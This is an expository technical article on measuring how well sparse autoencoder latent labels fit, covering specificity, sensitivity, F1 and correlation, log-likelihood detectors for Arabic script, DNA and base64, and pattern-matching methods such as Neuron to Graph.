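# Specificity and sensitivity tests for sparse autoencoder latent labels

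## Sparse autoencoder latents, their labels, and the two ways a label can fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part is called a latent. An SAE has thousands or millions of latents, but only a few are active at any moment. Researchers give a latent a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and often go on to discuss the label instead of the latent itself. In labeling a latent, they claim that it is active only where the concept is present and that it is active everywhere the concept is present. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

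### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time mostly works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. One explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, a particular combination of many neurons.

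An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two layers. The encoder computes an activation for each latent *i* from the model's activations *x*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i)$$

Here *w* holds the weights that the SAE learns for that latent, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from the latents that came out above zero:

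$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector *d* is the latent's decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the sum of two terms, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term trains the SAE to copy its input accurately. The second penalizes latent activation, so the SAE learns to use few latents per token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, which prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an SAE that turns 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average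 fewer than 300 of them were active on a token. This average is called L0.

Later designs enforce sparsity differently. The TopK encoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero.

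None of these training objectives refers to concepts. An SAE learns a latent for Arabic script only because that latent helps reconstruct activations with few active latents. A label is a guess, made after training, about what a latent represents.

### Where the label comes from

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the latent's activation on every token, and collect the passages with the highest activations. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate each latent with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. A person reads the passages and writes down what they have in common. When there are thousands of latents to label, a language model does this instead.

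Such a list includes only passages on which the latent fired (had an activation above zero), so it cannot contain a missed instance, which is a passage that fits the label but on which the latent did not fire. Lengthening the list from 20 texts to 20,000 would not help. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every passage on which this unit fires, and it scored highly under an automatic method that depends mostly on such passages. But the unit does not fire on any other "stop", although the label predicts that it would.

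The list is also a poor guide to weak firings, since reading 20 texts out of a thousand firings leaves 980 unread. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples, and that their other meanings show up at lower activations. Their annotator therefore scored samples from 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation. The choice of examples affects the label as well as its score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels score significantly better when the labelling model sees examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the top.

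A latent's top examples can also look coherent when the latent has no clear meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked two annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to mean anything, yet the top sentences for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. The study used BERT, an older language model, and did not test SAE latents. Latents may well do better, but people interpret them from their top examples in the same way.

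### Specificity and sensitivity

To test a label, we check for each token in a sample whether the concept is present and whether the latent fires. These two checks sort the tokens into four groups. Here are the counts for a latent labeled "Arabic script" in a sample of 1,000,000 tokens.

| | Arabic script present | Arabic script absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 810 (correct firings) | 190 (false firings) | 1,000 |
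| Latent silent | 490 (missed instances) | 998,510 (correct silences) | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Two of the proportions come from Bricken and colleagues, who found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which one of their latents fires. The figure of 1,000 firings is made up for the example, as are the numbers that depend on it, including the number of missed instances.

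Specificity is the share of firings on which the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all firings}} = \frac{810}{1{,}000} = 81\%$$

Sensitivity is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all instances}} = \frac{810}{1{,}300} \approx 62\%$$

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, puts them into one number and is high only when both are:

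$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 810}{1{,}000 + 1{,}300} \approx 0.70$$

In the SAE literature, specificity means what statisticians call precision, while sensitivity has its usual meaning, also known as recall. In medicine, specificity is the true-negative rate, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. By that definition the latent scores 99.98%, because it doesn't fire on 998,510 of the 998,700 tokens without Arabic script. That score is nearly useless. A latent that fired on 1,000 random tokens would land on Arabic script only once or twice and still score 99.9%, and a latent that never fired would score 100%. When a concept is this rare, tokens where the latent correctly doesn't fire dominate any measure that counts them.

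Plain accuracy has the same defect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures with two checks. One randomly removed half of a correct concept's instances, and the other doubled the concept's size by adding false instances. The score should fall in both cases. Accuracy failed both checks. Five measures, including F1, passed both. The share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept, a very commonly reported measure of specificity on the top examples, never dropped when the concept doubled in size.

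Precision and recall swap meanings between papers. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, treats the latent as a classifier that tries to detect the concept, so its precision metric measures specificity. Oikarinen and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires, so their recall measures specificity and their precision measures sensitivity.

Oikarinen and colleagues also give a toy example that shows why both scores are needed. A unit fires on pictures of pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a specificity of 100%, because everything the unit fires on is an animal, but a sensitivity of 50%, because the unit fires on only three of the six animals. The label "dog" has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 67%, because the unit also fires on the cat. Only "pet"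 scores 100% on both. The unit is the same throughout, so a low score can come entirely from the wording of the label, and if only specificity is reported, a broader label can raise the score.

### What the tester has to decide first

Someone has to make several choices before the counting starts, and these choices can change the scores in the table substantially.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the unit of counting. Suppose that the million tokens above come in 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each, that all the Arabic is in 20 passages, that the latent fires at least once in each of those, and that its 190 false firings fall in 190 other passages. If we count passages instead of tokens, sensitivity rises from 62% to 100% and specificity falls from 81% to under 10%. Bricken and colleagues counted tokens for their Arabic latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder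 Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent fires on short passages. With vision models the unit is often the whole image, as in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026). No single unit is the correct one, but scores from different units aren't comparable.

Evaluators must also choose a firing threshold. Klotz and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* count any activation above zero. Templeton and colleagues observe that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, but this lowers sensitivity. If a higher threshold removes the 300 weakest firings in the example, and half of those were on Arabic script, then 660 of the remaining 700 firings are correct. Specificity rises to 94%, sensitivity falls to 51%, and F1 falls to 0.66. Even with a threshold of zero,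 whether a latent fires depends on the SAE's design, because a TopK SAE sets a latent to zero whenever *k* others are stronger on that token.

Correlating the strength of the latent with the presence of the concept avoids thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation was better than F1 at picking out the correct label for units whose function they already knew, and they suspect that reducing activations to yes or no discards useful information. Klotz and colleagues discard this information deliberately, because they want a latent that means one thing when weak and another when strong to score badly.

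Specificity depends on how common the concept is in the sample, but sensitivity does not. The example latent fires on 62% of Arabic tokens and on about 0.02% of all others. On a test set that is half Arabic, these rates would give a specificity of 99.97%, up from 81%. So a specificity score from a balanced test set doesn't show what share of the latent's firings on ordinary text will be false. The corpus can also change the apparent concept. For one BERT neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top-activating sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events, or perhaps just began with a date, and those from novels suggested a different pattern. Across four corpora, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

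The hardest decision is what counts as an instance of a label. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The weak firings are errors under the label "Golden Gate Bridge" but correct under "San Francisco landmarks". Their latent for transit infrastructure responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, and faintly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. One could call the faint response an error or a stretched sense of "passage". A test can use a program that checks character sets, a human annotator or a language model to judge instances, but each gives somewhat different results. *SynthSAEBench* avoids the problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 predefined features, so the features present are known exactly, which is not possible for real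 text.

### Why the two errors matter differently

A false firing raises the suspicion that a latent responds to unrelated things, a problem with neurons that SAEs were largely designed to avoid. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into testing specificity than sensitivity because a latent that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. If the 190 false firings in the example fall on commas and spaces inside Arabic sentences, the label needs at most a small correction, but if they fall on computer code, the latent probably also responds to something unrelated to Arabic.

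A latent can respond to one thing only and still respond to just a fraction of the instances its label describes, for example because several narrower latents share the concept (feature splitting) or because a more specific latent has taken over some of the cases (absorption). Missed instances are therefore not evidence that a latent mixes concepts. Klotz and colleagues look for groups of latents that cover a concept together. They favour specificity when choosing members, because no single latent in a group needs high sensitivity.

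That is reasonable for someone asking whether the dictionary as a whole contains the concept. It is much less reassuring for someone who relies on one latent, because the more instances the latent misses, the less we can conclude when it doesn't fire. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent labeled "harmful requests". If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it can reveal how the model handles them in general, and its not firing is good evidence that a request is harmless. If it had the sensitivity of the Arabic example, it would miss 38 of every 100 harmful requests, and what researchers learned from it would apply only to the kind that activates it.

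## Building a detector for a concept from a log-likelihood ratio

To count correct firings and missed instances, a tester needs a way to decide whether the concept is present at each token. For a few concepts, a short program is enough. Bricken and colleagues wrote such programs, which they call proxies, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text with 64 characters. The proxies take only the text as input, so their design doesn't guarantee that they agree with a latent.

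### Scoring a string against the data at large

For a string of tokens *s*, the detector computes a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the string if the text is an instance of the concept, and the denominator is its probability in the data as a whole. All scores below use natural logarithms, so a score of +3 means the string is about 20 times as probable under the concept as in the data as a whole, and a score of 0 means it is equally probable under both.

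A latent's activation on a token can depend on earlier tokens. The Arabic latent, for example, might fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic string. Bricken and colleagues therefore score every string that ends at the token (the token alone, the last two tokens, the last three, and so on) and give the token the highest of these scores.

They estimate the denominator from unigram probabilities, that is, from how often each token occurs in the data regardless of its neighbours:

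$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

The numerator depends on the concept. For base64, they treat the string as random characters and multiply the characters' probabilities to get the probability of the string. Each of the 64 allowed characters has a probability of 1/64. Any other character has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ rather than zero, so that one stray character doesn't send the score to minus infinity. They model DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4. They also found the method helpful for hexadecimal and binary strings, although they did not use those detectors in the paper.

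To illustrate how the score behaves, suppose that three strings are each a single token and that each makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the data. Then −log P(s) is 11.51 for all three.

| String | Concept | Log-probability under the concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | DNA | 3 × log(1/4) = −4.16 | +7.4 |
| fr | base64 | 2 × log(1/64) = −8.32 | +3.2 |
| hello | base64 | 5 × log(1/64) = −20.79 | −9.3 |

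The token "hello" consists entirely of base64 characters, but it scores below zero because random base64 would produce those five characters about once in a billion tries, while "hello" makes up one in 100,000 tokens overall. In general, a token of *n* base64 characters scores above zero only if it is rarer than one in 64ⁿ, which is one in 4,096 for two characters and one in 262,144 for three. Short, rare tokens therefore score well even when they don't come from base64.

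"CAT" has the highest score of the three, though in ordinary text it rarely has anything to do with DNA. Bricken and colleagues therefore always score groups of at least two tokens when testing for DNA. If the token before "CAT" is "GAT", which is equally rare, the two scores add up to +14.7. Suppose instead that the token before it is " black", and that characters outside the DNA alphabet have the same probability of 10⁻¹⁰ as in base64. Each of the six characters in " black", including the space, then subtracts 23 points, and the total score drops to about −119.

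Taking the maximum over strings means that earlier tokens can raise a token's score but never lower it, because the token alone is always one of the candidates. After ten two-character pieces that score +3.2 each, "hello" gets about +23, which is the right result in the middle of a base64 string. But "fr" keeps at least its +3.2 wherever it occurs, even in a web page's language tag. For DNA, the two-token minimum partly fixes this problem.

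The detector also needs a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues use zero for both the DNA and Arabic scores, in the DNA case because the scores fell into two well-separated clusters. For a rare concept, a score just above zero is weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a string belongs to the concept is the likelihood ratio times the concept's base rate. "fr" is 24 times as probable under base64 as in the data at large, so if one token in 1,000 were base64, an occurrence of "fr" would have a 2.4% chance of being base64. The cut-off would have to be log 500, or about 6.2, for a positive result to mean "more likely than not". Long sequences that belong to the concept soon score above that, so the choice of cut-off matters mainly for short strings and for the first tokens of a sequence.

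### Scripts

A character model like the one for base64 would be awkward for Arabic, where some letters are much more common than others. Bricken and colleagues use the fact that Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts each script in its own blocks. Most Arabic characters, for example, are in the block from U+0600 to U+06FF. A program can check the blocks exactly, which gives the probability that a string is Arabic, P(Arabic | s). Bayes' rule turns this into the numerator of the score:

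$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Dividing by P(s) cancels the unigram term:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The rarity of the particular tokens has no effect on the script score. P(Arabic | s) is set to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. P(Arabic) is estimated by running the same check on a random sample of the data. If we take it to be 0.0013, the share of Arabic script among the training tokens, a string of complete characters scores log(1/0.0013) ≈ +6.6 if it is all Arabic and about −16.4 if it is not. The score is therefore in effect a yes-or-no classifier, and a cut-off at 0 gives the same answer as one at 5 or at −10.

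The exceptions are tokens that hold only part of a character. A tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, each holding one byte of the letter's code. The letter ث, for example, becomes the bytes \xd8 and \xab. A single one of these bytes belongs to no Unicode block, so Bricken and colleagues sample random occurrences of the token and use the fraction that occur in Arabic script as P(Arabic | s). A byte that occurred in Arabic 40% of the time would score +5.7, and one that did so 1% of the time would still score +2.0. With a cut-off at zero, a byte counts as Arabic if more than 0.13% of its occurrences are in Arabic, which is a generous standard. The second byte's score doesn't depend on this estimate, because the string that contains both bytes is a complete Arabic letter and scores +6.6.

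### The reason for a logarithm

Bricken and colleagues use a likelihood instead of a simpler yes-or-no test because they expect training to favour latents whose activations track log-likelihoods. This expectation is an intuition based on how latents affect logits, the numbers a language model computes in its last step, one for every possible next token. Up to a shared constant, the logits are the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. In the one-layer model they studied, a latent acts on the logits almost linearly, so doubling its activation doubles what it adds to each logit, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

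A short calculation makes this more exact. Take a token *t* that occurs only in Arabic script, and assume that the text after *s* stays in the same script as *s*. The ideal prediction for *t* is then

$$\log P(t \mid s) = \log P(t \mid \text{Arabic}) + \log P(\text{Arabic}) + \text{score}(s)$$

The first two terms don't depend on *s*, so the ideal log-probability of *t* rises one for one with the score. A latent whose activation is proportional to the score can supply exactly this increase.

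The argument is weaker for base64, because many base64 tokens also occur elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues note that there is reason to limit how much the model raises the probability of "fr", for example, since that token may already be likely as an abbreviation for French. For scripts, the logarithm hardly matters, because the score has only two values for complete characters. In deeper models, a latent also acts through later layers, so the linear relation is at best approximate.

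### Where the detector and the concept come apart

Punctuation is the simplest case. Arabic and Hebrew share spaces and many punctuation marks with other scripts, and the block check counts these as foreign. A space in the middle of a Hebrew sentence therefore scores as low as an English word. The Hebrew latent sometimes fires on such spaces, and these firings count as false, though most people would excuse them.

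The DNA detector has a similar problem with layout. Biologists often write sequences in groups of three, such as "TGG AGT". If the tokenizer attaches the space to the second group, and each token has an illustrative frequency of one in 100,000, the pair scores about −8. The letters contribute −8.3, the space −23.0 and the two tokens' rarity +23.0. A sequence written entirely this way would never score above zero. Bricken and colleagues found that their DNA detector missed strings with punctuation, spaces or missing bases, and that the latent was right in most of the disagreements they inspected.

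The base64 detector makes the opposite error and counts hexadecimal strings as base64, because their characters, 0–9 and A–F, are all in the base64 alphabet and the strings look so unlike ordinary text. The ratio compares the concept only with the data at large, not with rival concepts. A two-character hexadecimal token with the illustrative frequency scores +3.2 as base64 and +6.0 as hexadecimal, so a tester who ran both detectors and chose the concept with the higher score would classify it correctly. If the tester runs only the base64 detector, a latent that correctly ignores hexadecimal strings seems to miss instances of base64.

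The unigram background causes another error, because real text is much more predictable than independent tokens. Suppose that a tokenizer breaks a six-letter surname into three two-letter pieces, each with the illustrative frequency. The product of the three probabilities is 10⁻¹⁵, so the surname scores +9.6 as base64. If the surname actually occurs at one position in ten million, its score should be −8.8. A better background model would reduce the error but not remove it, since the last piece alone would still get +3.2.

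The Arabic Unicode blocks also cover Farsi and Urdu, so the detector can test the label "Arabic script" but not "Arabic". Similarly, a block check can't separate French from English, because both use the Latin script.

Most concepts have no distinctive set of characters. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, and say they picked their four latents because these were easy to analyse. One could estimate P(s | fantasy games) from a collection of texts about fantasy games, but choosing those texts requires the judgement that the detector was supposed to replace.

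### Patterns fitted to a latent's firings

Another way to get a detector is to derive it from the latent. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a program that turns the passages on which a neuron fires into a set of token patterns with wildcards. They applied it to the 18,432 neurons of a six-layer language model, before SAEs were in common use. The patterns serve as a label that a computer can run. For the unit that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", they could list both phrases, whereas an English label might say only "stop".

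The procedure starts with the 20 passages that activate the neuron most strongly and sets half aside for testing. In each remaining passage, it finds the token with the highest activation, removes everything else, and adds the preceding tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half of its original value. It then replaces each of these context tokens in turn with a padding token. If the activation falls a lot, the token is marked as important, and otherwise it becomes a wildcard. DistilBERT, a small language model, proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the procedure keeps those that still produce at least half of the activation. Finally, it stores all the patterns in a tree that is read backwards from the firing token. To predict whether the neuron fires on a new token, it looks up that token at the top of the tree and checks the preceding tokens against the branches.

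Foote and colleagues compared the predictions with the neuron's real firings, which they defined as activations above half of the neuron's maximum. They also tried two cruder methods, a table of the tokens that had activated the neuron and a table of those tokens with the five tokens before each. The pattern serves as the label here, so precision below measures sensitivity and recall measures specificity.

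| Method | First layer: precision, recall, F1 | Last layer: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.68, 0.37 |
| Single token | 0.45, 0.89, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.81, 0.27 |
| Token with five before it | 0.97, 0.13, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.26, 0.28 |

The single-token table predicts too many firings because it ignores context. The table with context is almost always right when it finds a match, but it seldom finds one because an exact run of six tokens rarely recurs. Neuron to Graph has a higher F1 score than either, but its lead shrinks in deeper layers. The authors attribute this to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract things that take many forms. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, likewise says that it seems to work better for neurons that respond to structure, such as the syntax of an "if" statement in code, than for neurons that respond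 to meaning.

These precision figures are probably too high, because the test passages also come from the neuron's top 20, which includes no passages where the neuron is silent. A related problem arises in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), where a language model writes a short rule for a set of tokens, such as "starts with b", and then picks the held-out tokens that satisfy it. The held-out samples contain fixed numbers of tokens from inside and outside the set, which favours broad rules in the same way that a half-Arabic test set inflates a latent's specificity. For sets defined by a letter, the study avoids the problem by computing F1 over the whole test vocabulary, which is possible because a program can check a token's first letter exactly, without using probabilities.

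Gao and colleagues applied the method to SAEs to measure how often a label predicts firings that don't happen. Asking GPT-4 to judge enough text was too expensive, while pattern matching costs almost nothing. Their version builds the patterns from up to 16 random firings of a latent instead of its strongest ones, and uses another 16 to measure recall. For each firing, it finds the shortest run of tokens, ending at the firing token, that still gives at least half of the original activation. It then tests which positions can become wildcards, and inserts a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on absolute position.

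One example latent has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has 0.06 and 0.05. The sample passages for the first are about pranks and puns. Its patterns seem to match words like "Prankster" but miss some of the others, so the latent fires nearly everywhere the patterns predict, but they account for only about half of its firings. The passages for the second contain dates, user names and long identification numbers. This latent could still be meaningful despite its low scores, because a rule about kinds of numbers would be hard to write as a list of token sequences.

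For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, patterns fitted best when the SAE had many latents and few were active on each token. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious firings. This is plausible, since a pattern built from 16 random firings will cover more of the latent's other firings if few of them are noise. But the score also depends on things other than the quality of a latent. Latents in a small SAE with 512 active at a time scored well because they fired so often that almost any pattern was right. Latents from earlier layers also fitted patterns better, although those from later layers were better at recovering known concepts. Gao and colleagues say that the method can capture only very simple patterns.

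They also used the patterns to measure how much of the model such labels explain. They replaced each latent's activation with the rescaled value its pattern predicts, rebuilt the model's internal activity from these values, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The patterns explained more than pairs of adjacent tokens alone could, and the results improved with larger and sparser SAEs.

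### Later uses and richer patterns

Researchers have kept using Neuron to Graph, though not always as a test. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) trained an SAE on a model that turns texts into vectors for search, built a pattern tree for each latent, and had GPT-4o-mini interpret the trees to produce English labels. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applied the method to latents that describe whole steps of a model's reasoning. F1 was highest at the loosest of three sparsity settings, which the paper attributes to tighter settings forcing several concepts into one latent. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary SAEs, where fewer active latents gave better patterns. The two kinds of SAE differ too much for a direct comparison, but a higher F1 from pattern matching evidently doesn't simply mean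 cleaner latents.

Other researchers have tried to make the patterns more expressive. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) works with latents for attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. It derives rules from the model's components instead of from a list of firings. One kind of rule allows a gap, as in "Vancouver … speaks", which predicts "English". Another depends on the absence of a token. The study measures precision and recall as it adds terms to each rule, which shows how complex a rule must be to reach a given accuracy. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a small formal language for labels. Its labels can specify an exact token, a word in all its forms or a category of meaning, and can limit any of these to a context. In principle, that would cover fantasy games. But string matching can't determine whether a word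 belongs to a category of meaning, so testing such a label again requires a judge, most likely a language model.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, set out to build a program that uses little compute to decide which of several language models should answer a query. They sort the 16,384 latents of an SAE into 128 families of latents that tend to fire in the same documents. The language model Claude Opus 5 reads the latents' labels and some of the tokens on which they fire, then writes regular expressions (standard text-search patterns) for each family. The pipeline scores each expression by Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. One ranking orders documents by the expression's output, and the other by how often the family fires. Claude Opus 5 then uses the scores to revise its expressions.

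The finished set of expressions chose models about as well as the best neural method in the comparison, with an average accuracy of 76.43% against 76.41%. This accuracy doesn't measure how well any expression matches any latent, because a family can contain more than 400 latents, the ranking is over whole documents, and the prompt asks for surface patterns such as punctuation and capitalisation instead of lists of topical words. The loop in which a language model proposes a detector and then corrects it against the firings would carry over to testing labels. A detector made this way can still show that a label is too broad or too narrow. But its agreement with the latent is weaker evidence than that of a detector written from the concept alone, because the model used the latent's own firings to correct it.

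## Tests of the Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew latents

Bricken and colleagues ran their detectors on their main SAE, which has 4,096 latents. They had trained the underlying one-layer language model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a standard collection of text. Each latent has a code, such as A/1/3450 for latent 3450 of SAE 1 on model A. Because several latents often respond to the same concept, Bricken and colleagues tested the most active latent for each of the four concepts.

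### Where the Arabic latent fires

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the firings of A/1/3450 but only 0.13% of the training tokens, so it is about 620 times as common among the firings as in the data. Its share of firings rises with activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so a weak firing is evidence of Arabic, although three out of four weak firings are on something else.

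Researchers disagree about how much these weak firings matter. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong firings matter most, because in a one-layer model a latent changes the output roughly in proportion to its activation. When they weight each firing by its activation, Arabic script accounts for most of the total.

The latent's effect on the model's output also fits the label. Its activation raises the probability of Arabic characters and of the bytes \xd8 and \xd9, with which many Arabic letters begin. In one short Arabic passage, setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. When the researchers held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the string "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model produced Arabic text. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector, and it doesn't follow from how the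 SAE was trained, because training uses only the neurons' activity, not the model's output.

### Where the Arabic latent is silent

The Arabic latent, A/1/3450, misses some Arabic. In a random sample of texts, it doesn't fire on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" (al-), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, fires in exactly those five places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last one, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. A fourth latent, A/1/1466, also responds to Arabic and related scripts. So at the tokens Bricken and colleagues examined, other latents in the dictionary fire on Arabic where A/1/3450 doesn't.

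The gaps at split letters make sense given what the model has to predict next. After the first byte of a letter, only a byte that completes the letter can follow. After a complete letter, the next token can be another letter, the first byte of one, or a space. Bricken and colleagues describe the same division for Chinese, where one latent fires on complete characters and final bytes, while another fires on first bytes and raises the probability of the bytes that can complete them. Something similar might explain "al-", since a noun or an adjective has to follow it. The label "Arabic script" describes the current token, but it can be useful for an SAE to have different latents for two Arabic tokens that lead to different predictions.

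Counting letters instead of tokens would remove the gaps at split letters, because the latent fires once on each one. The gaps at "al-" would remain.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar latent that fires mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, but not on all apostrophes. Removing it lowers the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. "Apostrophe before an s" may therefore be a better label than "apostrophe", though that label would need its own test.

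Bricken and colleagues call the gaps in their main latents rare and say that the activity of another latent often explains them. They support this with examples. A count would have been easy, because sensitivity follows from specificity, the base rate and how often the latent fires:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{\text{share of tokens on which the latent fires}}{\text{share of tokens that are Arabic}}$$

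Towards Monosemanticity reports that Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires and 0.13% of all tokens. With these figures, the latent's sensitivity would be 62% if it fired on 0.10% of tokens and 93% if it fired on 0.15%. The paper gives a correlation instead of the sensitivity.

### One correlation for two errors

The Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the detector's yes-or-no output is 0.74 across 40 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity that also accounts for how strongly the latent fires.

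The simplest case is a latent that only fires or doesn't fire, always with the same strength. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is known as the Matthews correlation coefficient. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves what the title states, for a number of correct silences that grows without limit. In the terms used here:

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}$$

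The example latent with a specificity of 81% and a sensitivity of 62% has a correlation of 0.71 by both the exact formula and the approximation. Tokens where the latent is correctly inactive have almost no effect on the correlation, whereas they make plain accuracy useless for rare concepts.

Real activations vary in strength. Let *a* be the latent's activation on a token and *c* the detector's answer, 1 or 0. If both the concept and the firings are rare, the averages of *a* and *c* are so close to zero that we can ignore them, and the correlation becomes

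$$r \approx \frac{\sum a\,c}{\sqrt{\sum a^2 \, \sum c}}$$

Squaring this and regrouping the terms gives a product of three factors:

$$r^2 \approx \text{sensitivity} \times S \times E$$

*S* is the share of the latent's squared activation that falls on the concept. It is a specificity in which a firing at 6 counts 36 times as much as a firing at 1. *E* measures how even the correct firings are in strength. It is the square of their average activation divided by the average of their squared activations. *E* is 1 if the correct firings are all equally strong, 0.75 if their strengths are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, and 0.5 if they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones.

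None of the factors can exceed 1, so a correlation of 0.74 means that the sensitivity is at least 0.74², or 55%, as judged by the detector. *S* must be above 81%, because the latent's stronger firings are more specific. If *S* is 95%, the sensitivity is 58% when *E* is 1, 77% when *E* is 0.75 and 96% when *E* is 0.6. Given this correlation, the latent could therefore miss very few Arabic tokens or as many as two-fifths of them.

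The formula also shows that most latents cannot reach a correlation of 1. A latent that never made an error, but whose activations followed an exponential distribution, would score only 0.71, less than A/1/3450 scores. Penalizing this variation in activation is odd, since Bricken and colleagues expect a latent's activation to rise with the likelihood of the concept.

Correlation has the advantage of needing no firing threshold and penalising weak false firings only slightly. It is also one of the measures that passed both checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. They found it unreliable when computed on a sample that combines top-activating texts with random ones, which is a common shortcut. The correlation over 40 million tokens avoids that shortcut.

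But the same two checks show that a low correlation doesn't reveal whether a label is too narrow or too broad. By the formula above, removing half of the concept's instances would multiply the correlation by √½, and so would adding an equal number of false ones. A score of 0.74 would fall to 0.52 in both cases. Similarly, a latent that fires with constant strength gets 0.74 if it has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 55%, and also if it has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 55%. The first latent fires only on the concept but misses nearly half of its instances, while nearly half of the second one's firings are unrelated to the concept. *SynthSAEBench* avoids the ambiguity by reporting precision, recall and F1 separately.

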